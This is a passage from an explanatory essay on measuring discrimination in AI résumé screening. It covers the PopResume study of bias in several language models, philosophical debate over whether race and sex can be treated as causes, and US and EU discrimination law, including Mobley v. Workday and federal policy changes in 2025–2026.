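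Yu and colleagues estimated the averages from the scores the résumés had already received, without rescoring each résumé with different qualifications or a different name. They used some models that predict the score and others that predict the applicant's sex or race. The second kind lets them give more weight to résumés that resemble the group of interest. The final estimate remains accurate if at least one of the two models works well at each of the method's several stages.

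#### The results

Yu and colleagues analysed 120 cases, one for each combination of five occupations, three résumé formats, two protected attributes (sex and race) and four models per format. In 80 of them, the résumés did not state the applicant's sex or race or include a photograph.

| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| A direct effect, although the résumé didn't state sex or race | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects that cancelled | 6 of 120 |
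| An effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| An effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

A case can fit more than one pattern. When GPT-4o mini scored software developers, the average scores for men and women differed by only 0.03 points. According to the estimates, qualifications raised men's scores by 1.6 points relative to women's, while proxies lowered them by 0.8 and the direct effect lowered them by 0.9.

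Most of the effects were small, usually less than 3 points on the 100-point scale. For race, the largest total effects came from Mistral 7B, which scored non-white accountants 4.3 points higher than white ones. The data may understate racial bias, because Yu and colleagues chose first names without regard to race. Only the surname and the state could suggest an applicant's race, not first names such as Lakisha or Jamal.

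Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. The largest increase was for construction labourers scored by InternVL2, from 0.1 points in favour of men to 7.4. The photographs were computer-generated, so they may also have differed in hairstyle, glasses or other details that the researchers hadn't controlled.

### What the "direct" effect measures

A text model can respond to an applicant's sex only through the text of the résumé. Yu and colleagues interpret a direct effect in an unlabelled résumé as a sign that the model inferred the applicant's sex or race from clues such as the name or education, and then used it. But if the model infers sex from a first name, the influence passes through the name, which Yu and colleagues classify as a proxy, so the effect is indirect. Once the name, address, education, experience, age and race were set, the rules that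 produced the résumés made no further use of sex. A man and a woman who matched on all of these would therefore have equivalent résumés, and the direct effect of sex should be zero.

The estimates are probably nonzero because the analysis didn't hold all of these fixed. To make the calculations more stable, Yu and colleagues sorted first names into three classes: typically male, typically female and neutral. A name counted as typically male or female if more than 75% of the people with it were of that sex. The neutral class could therefore contain one name that is 70% male and another that is 70% female. If a model responds differently to those two names, the analysis counts the difference as a direct effect of sex, although it comes from the names.

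The same problem affects qualifications, because the analysis puts associate's and bachelor's degrees in one class. Suppose 60% of the women in that class have a bachelor's degree but only 50% of the men do, and the model gives a bachelor's degree 10 extra points. Women would score 1 point higher on average, and the analysis would count this as a direct effect. An auditor could conclude that the model discriminates against men when it is rewarding a higher degree.

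Some of the comparisons also have little data. Estimating S(m, w, w), the average score of men with women's qualifications and women's names, requires men with typically female names, and there are few of them. An error in this estimate shifts the direct and indirect effects by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the total doesn't change. If the estimate is 4 points too high, the direct effect is 4 points too high and the indirect effect is 4 points too low.

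The results are consistent with this kind of error. The direct and proxy effects have opposite signs in 13 of the 20 cases in which a model read text résumés and the protected attribute was sex. The table shows six of the 20 cases, with positive numbers favouring men. The fourth column adds the direct and proxy effects, and some totals differ slightly from the sum of the numbers shown because of rounding.

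| Model and occupation | Direct | Proxies | Direct + proxies | Qualifications | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, construction labourers | −2.4 | +2.4 | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, accountants | +5.3 | −6.2 | −1.0 | +2.0 | +1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, software developers | −0.1 | −1.5 | −1.6 | +2.8 | +1.2 |
| Mistral 7B, software developers | −0.9 | −0.7 | −1.6 | +1.4 | −0.2 |
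| GPT-4o mini, software developers | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.7 | +1.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, software developers | +0.5 | −2.5 | −2.1 | +2.7 | +0.7 |

In the first row, the direct and proxy effects cancel almost exactly. Yu and colleagues count this as hidden discrimination, but the result could equally come from a model that ignores sex, with a single estimation error entering the two effects with opposite signs.

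For a model that reads only text, the sum in the fourth column is probably more reliable than either of its parts. Among software developers, the direct effect favours women for three models and men for the fourth, but the sum favours women by about 2 points for all four. This agrees with the results for most of the newer models in Gao and colleagues' name tests. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, removing the name eliminated nearly all the advantage for women, which is further evidence that a text model's response to sex comes mainly through the name. The sum in PopResume may still include some effects of education because the classes are broad.

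These objections don't apply in the same way to the photographs. A photograph can show the applicant's sex, and the analysis doesn't treat the photograph as a mediator, so its influence belongs in the direct effect. With InternVL2, the total gap for construction labourers also rose, from 0.1 points to 7.2. An error that only moved points between paths could not have caused that rise.

Qualification effects are the main thing PopResume adds to name tests. For software developers, all four text models scored men 1.4 to 2.8 points higher because of differences in education and experience, which a name test would not find. However, the data describe people who already have these jobs, and applicants may differ from them. For example, if employers had required more of women, the women they hired would be better qualified than the men. The résumés also omit the kind of difference in the worked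 example, because the rules assigned majors without regard to sex.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether their method recovers a known bias. An auditor could check much of this by combining the two approaches. The auditor would keep the realistic résumés, give each one a new name typical of the other sex, and have the model score it again. The average change in score would measure the effect of the name, with no need to estimate how men with women's names would score. The auditor could then compare men's and women's résumés under the same set of names to measure the effect of the résumés' other differences.

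The results would need updating for each new model. None of the seven models in PopResume is among the leading ones today, and Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the direction of a bias can reverse from one generation of models to the next.

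## Whether race and sex can be treated as causes

All the causal graphs so far have a node for race or sex, with arrows running from it to other nodes. To use such a graph, an analyst has to suppose that a person's race or sex could be different while certain other things stayed the same. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) traces this idea to a US court case that Judea Pearl cites, Carson v. Bethlehem Steel. The court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. Some philosophers and social scientists argue that asking this question misunderstands what race is. If they are right, some of the arrows in the worked example don't represent causes, and it is unclear what cutting them would mean.

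### The same applicant, but of another race

The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin raised an early version of this problem. They held that a cause must be something an experimenter could, at least in principle, do to a person, a view they summarized as "no causation without manipulation". Nobody can give an adult applicant a different race. People also have a race from birth, so their schooling, speech and work history come later and may be partly results of it. An analyst who holds these fixed may therefore remove part of the effect of race.

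Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the practical difficulty of changing a person's race is irrelevant, since actors and fictitious résumés can get around it. On her constructivist view, racial categories came from slavery, colonisation, segregation and other practices, and skin colour matters because those practices made it a sign of a person's place in society. Imagining "the same applicant, but white" therefore requires us to reduce race to its signs, as if it were a physical trait like freckles.

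She compares this to asking how being Germany rather than Uruguay affects some national statistic, with history, language and institutions held fixed. Without those, nothing about being Germany remains that could affect the statistic.

An employer who rejects people with freckles is irrational and unkind, but countries don't amend their constitutions to address such rejections. Kohler-Hausmann argues that racial discrimination is a distinct wrong because of how race already affects people's lives. Calling a decision discriminatory therefore requires an account of the category and a view of how its members ought to be treated.

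She still accepts experiments with fictitious applications as evidence of discrimination. Most people agree that applicants with the listed credentials deserve the same response whatever their race. But she denies that the applicants are identical apart from race. If a city's Black neighbourhoods have worse schools, a recruiter may value the same high-school diploma differently depending on the applicant's race. The experimenter could put a well-known, mostly white school on both résumés, but that might prompt other assumptions about the Black applicant.

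In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) apply the objection to counterfactual fairness. They describe the views that race is biological, that it doesn't exist, and that it is socially constructed, and conclude that counterfactual fairness probably needs the first, which they consider scientifically outdated. Their case against combining counterfactual fairness with constructivism is weak, because citizenship is also socially constructed, yet we can sensibly ask whether an employer would have hired someone if they had been a citizen. They also describe counterfactual fairness as holding everything else about the person the same, although Kusner and colleagues let the consequences of the attribute change.

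A better question is which facts about a person should stay fixed when we imagine changing their race or sex. In the worked example, we fixed U, the applicant's inclination towards computer science. But if growing up as a girl shaped a woman's inclination, it is hard to say what that inclination would have been if she had been a man.

### Cutting the arrow from gender to major

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that many of the arrows drawn from sex in causal diagrams represent what philosophers call constitutive relations rather than causal ones. Hydrogen and oxygen atoms constitute a water molecule because they make it up, whereas a thrown rock causes a window to break.

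Their main analogy is Catholicism. An analyst could draw an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass", then delete it and leave the rest of the graph alone. One Catholic can stop going to Mass, but if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, being Catholic would no longer mean the same thing, and we couldn't expect it to have the same effects.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about the arrow from sex to choice of department at Berkeley. They say it partly represents people's view of maths as a subject for men, and that this view is part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman. Causal graphs assume modularity, meaning that one equation can change while the others stay the same. If choice of subject is part of what makes up the category of sex, changing that choice may also change how employers respond to men and women.

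When we cut the arrow from Gender to Major in the worked example, everyone got the same chance of studying computer science, and the hiring gap fell from 22 points to 10. The remaining gap came entirely from the employer's direct preference for men. Assigning degree subjects by lottery would be one real way to make this change. The employer's attitudes might well survive a lottery, at least at first, so 10 points could be about right. But people who object to the imbalance usually want girls and boys to grow up equally likely to choose computing. That would take changes in homes, schools and workplaces, and the employer might then stop thinking of computing as men's work.

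Suppose half of the employer's 10-point preference depends on that association. Cutting Gender → Major would then reduce the gap from 22 points to 5, a drop of 17. Cutting only Gender → Hired would still remove 10 points. The two reductions add up to 27 points, more than the whole gap, so we can't divide the gap between the two paths by cutting each one in turn.

A defender of causal models could say that the graph lacks a variable for the stereotype, which affects both equations. Adding one would fix the arithmetic, but all 1,000 applicants lived with the same stereotype, so their records can't show what would happen without it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also make the stronger claim that the category itself would change without the stereotype. How far this applies to majors depends on which features make up the category, and they don't offer a test for identifying those features.

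The stronger claim matters less when the question is about one applicant in an unchanged society, because one woman studying computer science doesn't change what it means to be a woman. But the question is still ambiguous. Weinberger (2023) points out in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that changing someone's race could mean changing their appearance, how other people see them, or the society they live in, each with different effects. A girl whose parents raised her as a boy might make different choices from one whose teachers merely mistook her for a boy. The records don't show that either would have had the men's 60% chance of studying computer science.

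The indirect effect of 12 points is the product of two numbers, and the objection affects them differently. The first is the 40-point difference between the shares of men and women who studied computer science, which is a fact about the applicants, whatever explains it. The second is the 30-point premium the employer gives to a computer science degree, which an experimenter could check by varying the degree on fictitious résumés.

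The 12 points can therefore mean that the gap among these applicants would shrink by 12 points if the employer stopped rewarding the degree. This claim involves changing the employer's behaviour, not an applicant's gender. But if the objection holds, we can't call the 12 points an effect of gender or say which degree a particular woman would have chosen as a man. Counterfactual fairness and the methods that correct individual applicants' records both need statements of that kind.

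### Perceived race and actual race

In 2011, James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed a way around the statisticians' objection. As Kohler-Hausmann explains, they study how an applicant's perceived race affects the decision-maker, not how race affects the applicant. The cause takes effect when the decision-maker first perceives the applicant's race. An experimenter can vary perceived race by changing the name on a résumé.

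The timing also determines what an analyst may hold fixed. An applicant earns a degree before the recruiter sees the name, so the analyst can compare applicants with the same degree. An interview rating comes afterwards and may reflect the recruiter's prejudice, so holding it fixed could hide discrimination.

Perceived and actual membership can differ, and a graph of the worked example then needs separate nodes for them:

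Gender → Major → Hired

Gender → Name → Perceived gender → Hired

Suppose the recruiter mistakes 20% of the women for men because of their names, equally often whatever the woman's degree, and never mistakes a man for a woman. The direct effect in the records is 10 points, averaged over all the women, including those who escape the penalty. The penalty for being perceived as a woman must be 12.5 points, because 80% of 12.5 is 10. An experiment with unmistakable names would find 12.5 points rather than 10, and both figures are correct.

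Perceived gender can't replace gender at the start of the causal path through an applicant's college major, because the recruiter formed an impression of her too late to affect what she studied. Weinberger makes this point about race and qualifications. Greiner and Rubin's approach, which treats the perceived trait as the cause, can therefore measure direct discrimination by a screener, but not effects that pass through education and work history. Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that their approach depends on being willing to excuse the decision-maker from responsibility for earlier events.

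Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, object even to the part about direct discrimination. They argue that people who perceive race also perceive a set of associations, which change how they interpret everything else. They cite an experiment in which people were more likely to consider a push violent if a Black man did it than if a white man did. In their example, a prosecutor learns that police arrested two people, one white and one Black, in the same poor, mostly Black neighbourhood. Only the white person's presence there seems unexpected, so the shared location makes the two cases alike in one way and different in another.

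Similarly, in the worked example, the counterfactually fair predictor scores a woman with a computer science degree higher than a man with one, because it treats her degree as stronger evidence of keenness. Whether that is unfair to men depends on whether an employer should be allowed to weigh the same degree differently for men and women.

This is a good argument against treating every difference as discrimination, or every absence of a difference as fairness, but a weaker one against measuring the difference. If an auditor gives software the same résumé under two names, the change in score includes any change in how the program interprets the rest of the text. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say they don't consider empirical tests of discrimination impossible, but they want researchers to state their assumptions about what race is and which treatment is fair.

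### Bundles and signals

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks", with elements such as skin colour, name, neighbourhood and dialect. Researchers can't change the whole bundle, but they can change some of its elements. This approach covers more than studying perceived race does, because an experimenter can vary an applicant's neighbourhood or school and measure the employer's response to each. In the worked example, it would support an experiment on the arrow from Major to Hired, but it would not explain how gender affected the major.

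Kohler-Hausmann objects that when one component of race changes, the others may not keep their meaning. This seems a minor problem for a single résumé, but a serious one for a claim about a society in which Black and white people had the same schools and incomes.

Weinberger objects that the bundle-of-sticks metaphor doesn't explain how researchers choose the sticks. For example, Bertrand and Mullainathan dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, although both are more common among African-Americans, because the experiment needed names that recruiters would recognise as signs of race. If a name mattered as a part of race, those names would have been useful. The metaphor also gives no rule for deciding whether a computer science degree belongs in the bundle for gender.

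Weinberger proposes that these experiments manipulate a signal. Write C for the category, S for its signal and Y for the decision:

C → S → Y

The experimenter leaves C (race, for example) unchanged and gives its signal S (such as a name) the value it would normally have if C were different. Weinberger compares this to testing whether authenticity raises the price of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a researcher can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. Authenticity matters only because of how a society values art, yet it is distinct from the label. Similarly, race can be a social construction without being identical to the names that signal it.

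Weinberger accepts that moral assumptions determine which paths count as discrimination. But he argues that the law still needs the causal question, to tell whether an employer rejected someone because of their race or simply disliked them. A complaint of racial discrimination would be much weaker if the employer would have treated the person the same way had they been of another race. Kohler-Hausmann agrees that such claims about how someone would have been treated can be true. In the Eddie Murphy sketch she discusses, a shopkeeper gives Murphy a free newspaper only when he looks white. But she says this difference alone isn't what makes the act discriminatory.

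Weinberger suggests that discrimination may require the perception to be accurate, so an employer who rejects a white applicant after mistaking them for Black would not have discriminated by race. He admits that this is controversial, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite scholars who take the opposite view. The opposite view seems more sensible for hiring software, since a program that gives lower scores to applicants named Lakisha does so whatever their race.

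Signal manipulation works best when there are few signals. Weinberger describes a play that restaged a 2016 US presidential debate with a man as Hillary Clinton and a woman as Donald Trump, using the same words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. A smile may look different on a man, so perhaps the actor should have smiled less. But then his voice, clothes and gestures might need adjusting too, with no obvious place to stop. Weinberger concedes that at this point the question no longer has a clear causal meaning. The method therefore suits a short written application better than a recorded interview.

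The effect of sex on choice of major is even harder to test, because the choice follows years of encounters with parents, teachers and classmates. Researchers can test some of these encounters separately, for example by sending school advisers identical transcripts under boys' and girls' names. The results could show that particular people steer girls away from computing, but combining them wouldn't give the 0.4 coefficient in the equation for Major.

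Path-specific methods may not fully account for this history. They follow race or sex through schooling and work, but they still begin by switching race between Black and white at the top of a graph, as another essay in Phenomenal World (2019) observes. Ghai and Mueller's edited hiring records, for example, contain many more women with computer science degrees than the originals. If the constructivists are right, those records don't show what the women would have studied had gender made no difference. An analyst could still train a hiring model on them, but would have to justify that by the model's decisions about real applicants.

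## Which paths count as discrimination

A causal graph shows how much of the gap between men and women runs along each path. Deciding which of those paths count as discrimination requires a moral or legal judgement that can't be derived from the hiring records, so two people can agree on every arrow and number in the graph and still disagree about whether the employer discriminated.

Suppose we look more closely at the employer in the worked example and find that its 22-point gap breaks down like this:

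Gender → First name → Hired: 6 points

Gender → Career gap → Hired: 2 points

Gender → Hired: 2 points

Gender → Major → Hired: 12 points

The extra nodes let us divide the 10 points that we called the direct effect into a penalty for women's names, a penalty for career gaps, and a remainder that could arise in interviews. The career-gap figure assumes that 30% of the women and 10% of the men have a gap, and that the employer lowers the hiring chance of anyone with a gap by 10 points.

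### The case for and against each path

The arrow that runs straight from Gender to Hired is the easiest to condemn, because it means the employer prefers a man to an equally suitable woman. But the arrow covers everything the graph leaves out, so the employer's best reply is that the 2 points might come from a coding test that the records omit. Hardly anyone defends the preference itself, although US law makes a narrow exception for jobs that genuinely require a person of a particular sex, religion or national origin, but not for jobs said to require a particular race.

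A first name has no bearing on the job, and a penalty for women's names does the same harm as a penalty for women. Names also suggest social class, but a guess about someone's class is a poor reason to reject them. An employer that didn't know its software was using names has a weak defense, because it could have found out by changing the names on some résumés.

The degree is harder to judge. The employer needs people who can program, and it didn't decide who studied computer science. If it ignored the degree, it might hire worse programmers to make up for inequalities that arose in schools and families. But the employer chose to reward the degree, and by how much, which turns an inequality in education into one in employment. A woman who taught herself to program gets no credit for it under this rule. How responsible the employer should be held for the 12 points therefore depends on how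 well the degree predicts good work and whether some other measure would predict it equally well.

Penalising career gaps raises a similar problem, and the employer's defence is weaker. A year spent looking after a child is weak evidence of someone's ability, but skills fade, and an employer whose tools change quickly has a reason to want recent experience. That reason is much stronger for a five-year gap that ended last week than for a six-month gap in 2018. If the employer penalised only women's career gaps, it would be treating men and women with the same history differently, and fading skills would not justify that.

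An analyst could hold the employer responsible for 8 points (the name and the direct arrow), 10 (adding career gaps) or all 22. Xiang, in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, expects courts to be sceptical of software developers who make this choice themselves, because which causal relationships amount to illegal discrimination is a legal question. She gives the example of test scores in school admissions. Whether people accept a path through the scores depends on whether they think the scores measure ability or understate the ability of minorities and immigrants.

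### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids US employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, such as rejecting someone because she is a woman. Disparate impact is the unequal effect of a practice that looks neutral, and an employer can be liable for it without intending to discriminate.

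The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971). The company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company.

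Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that would narrow such claims, describes how a case proceeds:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
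3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

In the worked example, a rejected woman could challenge the reward for computer science degrees, which accounts for 12 points of the gap. The employer would answer that computer science graduates write better software. She might then propose a coding test. If 50% of the men and 30% of the women would pass it, and the employer gave a pass the same 30-point reward, the gap along this path would fall from 12 points to 6 without changing the number of people hired. To win, she would have to show that selecting by the test yields equally good programmers.

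| Path | Share of the gap | Closest legal claim | Employer's likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender → Hired | 2 points | Disparate treatment | An unrecorded qualification explains it |
| Gender → First name → Hired | 6 points | Disparate treatment, if intentional | Nobody knew the software used names |
| Gender → Career gap → Hired | 2 points | Disparate impact | The job needs recent experience |
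| Gender → Major → Hired | 12 points | Disparate impact | The job needs programming skills |

### Where the legal and causal categories differ

Disparate treatment can occur through an indirect effect. In the graph, the name is a mediator, so its 6 points are an indirect effect, but a recruiter who rejects women's applications on seeing their names is committing disparate treatment. Equating disparate treatment with the direct effect and disparate impact with the indirect effect therefore works for the direct arrow and the degree, but not for the name.

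Intent causes another mismatch, because a direct effect is a difference in outcomes regardless of what anyone intended. Xiang points out that it is unclear what would count as evidence of intent when software makes the decision, since the program has no motives and its developers may have meant no harm. If a court found no intent behind a program's penalty for women's names, the applicant could still claim disparate impact, and the employer would struggle to show that the penalty was necessary for the job.

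Disparate impact also involves a different cause. An indirect effect measures how gender changes the decision by changing the degree. In a disparate-impact case, the applicant has to show that the employer's practice caused the gap, and it doesn't matter why men and women have different degrees. For example, when the employer also favoured applicants over 30, the extra 4 points of the gap were spurious in the causal sense. But the employer's preference for older applicants produced those 4 points, so a woman could challenge it.

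Disparate treatment and disparate impact raise different causal questions, which complicates Xiang's case for causal methods. She argues that they suit US law because Title VII prohibits decisions made "because of" a protected attribute, and because the Supreme Court required "robust causality" for disparate-impact claims in a 2015 housing case, Texas v. Inclusive Communities. But the phrase in the statute concerns whether race or sex affected the decision, while the requirement in the housing case concerns whether a policy produced the disparity. A causal graph can help with both if the analyst changes the applicant's perceived gender for disparate treatment and the employer's rule for disparate impact. The objection that sex isn't a separable cause is therefore weaker against disparate-impact claims, which don't require anyone to imagine a woman as a man.

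Xiang similarly distinguishes whether a company would have hired a woman if it had perceived her as a man from whether it would have hired her if she had been born male. Disparate treatment is closer to the first question and covers 8 of the 22 points. Counterfactual fairness is closer to the second and counts all 22 against the employer. Xiang warns that existing counterfactual fairness methods may create their own legal complications and shouldn't be treated as representative of causal methods in general.

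#### Business necessity

A feature that passes the business necessity test resembles what Kilbertus and colleagues call a resolving variable. Their criterion does not cover alternatives, but a court can still consider them, including giving the same academic degree less weight.

Xiang thinks an employer could usually defend a hiring algorithm in practice. She imagines one that predicts first-year performance reviews from applicants' experience and college major. A rejected woman with an economics degree complains, and the employer replies that in its data, people with computer science degrees got better reviews. If prejudiced managers wrote those reviews, their prejudice would strengthen the employer's defence.

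She also expects applicants to struggle to find an equally effective alternative, because correcting a bias usually makes a model less accurate on the old data. In the worked example, reducing the gender-blind model's premium for a computer science degree to the degree's true effect would narrow the gap in scores. But the model would then predict the employer's past decisions slightly less well, and an employer that measured effectiveness by those decisions could reject the fairer model as less effective.

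Xiang may be too pessimistic here. She notes elsewhere that models with different weights on their features can perform about equally well, so an employer may be able to choose one with a smaller gap.

### The legal risk of correcting bias

An employer may commit disparate treatment by trying to correct a gap. *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (Salem, Desai and Gupta, 2022) describes two disputes involving Microsoft. In 2020 Microsoft agreed to pay $3 million to settle concerns raised by the Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors about hiring disparities affecting Asian applicants. The office also questioned whether Microsoft's plan to double its number of Black managers and senior leaders discriminated by race.

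The leading case is Ricci v. DeStefano (2009). The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, used exams to choose firefighters for promotion. Only white and Hispanic candidates scored high enough, so the city threw out the results, saying it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have been liable if it had kept the results.

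Some computer scientists and lawyers concluded from Ricci v. DeStefano that nobody may correct an algorithm after training it. Xiang considers this too broad, because the firefighters in that case had spent time and money preparing for a particular exam, whereas job applicants rarely prepare for a particular version of a program, and companies update their software all the time. The Court also did not object to the racially balanced panels that the city assembled when it designed the process. But Xiang finds it very unclear how the Court would treat an employer that corrected an algorithm on its own initiative.

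The risk probably depends on when a method uses gender and what it aims to achieve:

| Method | When it uses gender | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs | When deciding on each applicant | Equal selection rates |
| Reweighing | In training only | Equal hiring rates in the training data |
| Cutting Gender → Hired | In training only | Removing the employer's preference for men |
| Cutting Major → Hired | In training only | Removing the gap that runs through degrees |

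Separate cut-offs for men and women carry the most legal risk. To hire equal numbers of each, the employer in the worked example has to reject some men with computer science degrees while accepting women without one. Any of those men could point to a woman with a lower score who was hired because of her sex. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly forbids employers to use different cut-offs by race or sex for employment-related tests, which may well include an algorithm's score. Methods that recalculate each woman's features as if she were a man carry a similar risk.

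Reweighing produces a model that can treat men and women with the same degree alike. The method uses gender only in training, but Xiang advises against relying on that distinction, because a court that objected to gender in the finished model might also object to it in the training data. She also thinks that methods aimed at equal group outcomes resemble racial balancing, which US courts distrust. The weights in the worked example would be awkward evidence because they give female computer scientists a higher hiring rate than male ones.

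Editing the data to remove the employer's own preference is easier to defend. Xiang describes a company whose managers promoted women less often than men with similar reviews, qualifications and experience. The company could model how managers decided about men, apply that model to the women's records, and train its software on the result. This would use sex to stop the software from learning the managers' preference, and the software would hold everyone to the same standard. Xiang argues that one could call this neutral even though it uses the protected attribute.

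That argument supports cutting Gender → Hired much better than cutting Major → Hired, because the employer may not have caused the difference that cutting Major → Hired removes. The correction also creates a record of the bias. If a company documents a 10-point preference for men in order to remove it, the women it rejected could use that record as evidence against it.

Salem and colleagues propose a different approach based on banding, which treats scores as tied when they are too close to separate reliably. If a test is less accurate for some groups, an employer may not be able to tell whether a Latina applicant's 85% is worse than a white man's 90%, even though it can rank him above another white man who scored 83%. Admitting this uncertainty is easier to justify than adding points to someone's score, but the employer still needs a rule for choosing among tied applicants.

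### Federal policy since April 2025

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact claims a low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told the EEOC that the agency's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional and that Title VII covers only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

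Its opinion makes every step of a case harder for applicants. They must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity. The employer then needs only a rational business purpose, and aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks are presumed to be job-related. Any alternative practice must serve the employer equally well, including on cost, and the employer wins if it is reasonably debatable whether it does.

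On this reading, the woman who challenged the reward for computer science degrees would almost certainly lose, because a computing degree is plausibly relevant to programming and a coding test costs more than reading a line on a résumé. The career-gap penalty would probably be allowed too. A penalty for women's names would not be allowed, because it has no plausible connection to the job.

The Office mainly argues that liability for unequal results pushes employers towards quotas, and it treats Ricci as an example. It adds that even a neutral-looking measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. That view would put reweighing at legal risk, and perhaps any edit made to shrink a gap between racial groups. The Office accepts race-conscious remedies for specific, identified past discrimination, which leaves some room for removing an employer's own proven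 racial preference.

Griggs is difficult to reconcile with this reading, because the company lost even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office replies that there was a serious risk of intent in that case, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a written test on the day Title VII took effect. That may explain why the justices were suspicious, but they said that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that the test for any screening device should be whether it measures what the job requires, and that AI screeners can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain.

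The DOJ opinion doesn't change Title VII, and applicants can still bring disparate-impact suits themselves, according to *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026). Courts will decide whether the opinion is right. An employer that stops checking its software because federal agencies have lost interest could therefore still lose a private suit.

The EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action effective 6 July 2026, and employers can no longer defend themselves by saying that they relied on those guidelines in good faith (Venable, *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines*, 2026). The Supreme Court decisions that allow some voluntary affirmative action still stand (J. J. Keller, *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans*, 2026). In October the agency voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal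 histories (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026). It also sent the White House its plan to rescind the guidelines on selection procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda listed January 2027 as the effective date for that change.

These changes make causal analysis more useful in court, but they also make cases harder to win. An applicant who must prove that one practice caused a disparity needs to separate the 12 points that run through the degree from the other 10. If a language model reads the whole résumé, there may be no separate practice to identify. Title VII lets a court treat the whole process as one practice if the applicant shows that its elements can't be separated.

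### Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent test of these claims is a case against Workday, whose software many large employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023 after companies that used the software rejected him more than 100 times, often within minutes of his applying. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that, according to court filings, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through Workday's tools in the relevant period.

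On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss most of the disputed claims. She held that Workday could be liable under California law even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because it allegedly directed the screening from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software violates the Americans with Disabilities Act by using gaps in employment history as a proxy for disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, but claims about Black applicants, women and people over 40 remained. The ruling lets the case continue but does not establish that the software discriminated.

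Workday denies wrongdoing and says that its technology uses only job qualifications, not protected traits. That answers a claim that the software uses an applicant's race or sex directly, but it is a weaker answer to the career-gap claim, because a program can penalise disabled people through their work histories even if it has no data on their disabilities.

The Office of Legal Counsel's June opinion interpreted Title VII and expressly left age discrimination aside, so its reasoning doesn't settle Mobley's claims under the age, disability and California laws. A path that a court excuses under one statute could still create liability under another.

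### Illinois, New York City and the European Union

Some state and local rules are more specific about hiring software. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and from using postcodes as a proxy for them. The postcode ban explicitly rules out one path. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an independent audit of automated hiring tools within the year before their use. The auditor compares selection rates or scores by sex, race and the two combined, and the employer must publish a summary and notify applicants. The law sets no maximum gap between groups and doesn't require anyone to explain what caused a gap, so the two employers in the worked example could publish identical audits.

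The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes software for recruiting and selecting people as high-risk. Developers of this software must examine their training data for likely biases and take steps to prevent or reduce them, and employers must assign competent people to oversee the software. The Act also lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards, when they can't otherwise detect and correct bias. A developer in Europe may therefore have explicit permission to use data that American employers hesitate to use. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

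## Can the causal graph be known?

So far we have known the causal graph of the worked example because we made it up. A real employer has only its records, and those records give trustworthy direct and indirect effects only under certain conditions:

- The graph has the right arrows, or at least separates mediators from confounders correctly.
- The records include every important common cause of the variables, especially of the mediator and the decision.
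- Men and women overlap, meaning that the records contain enough of both at each value of the mediator.

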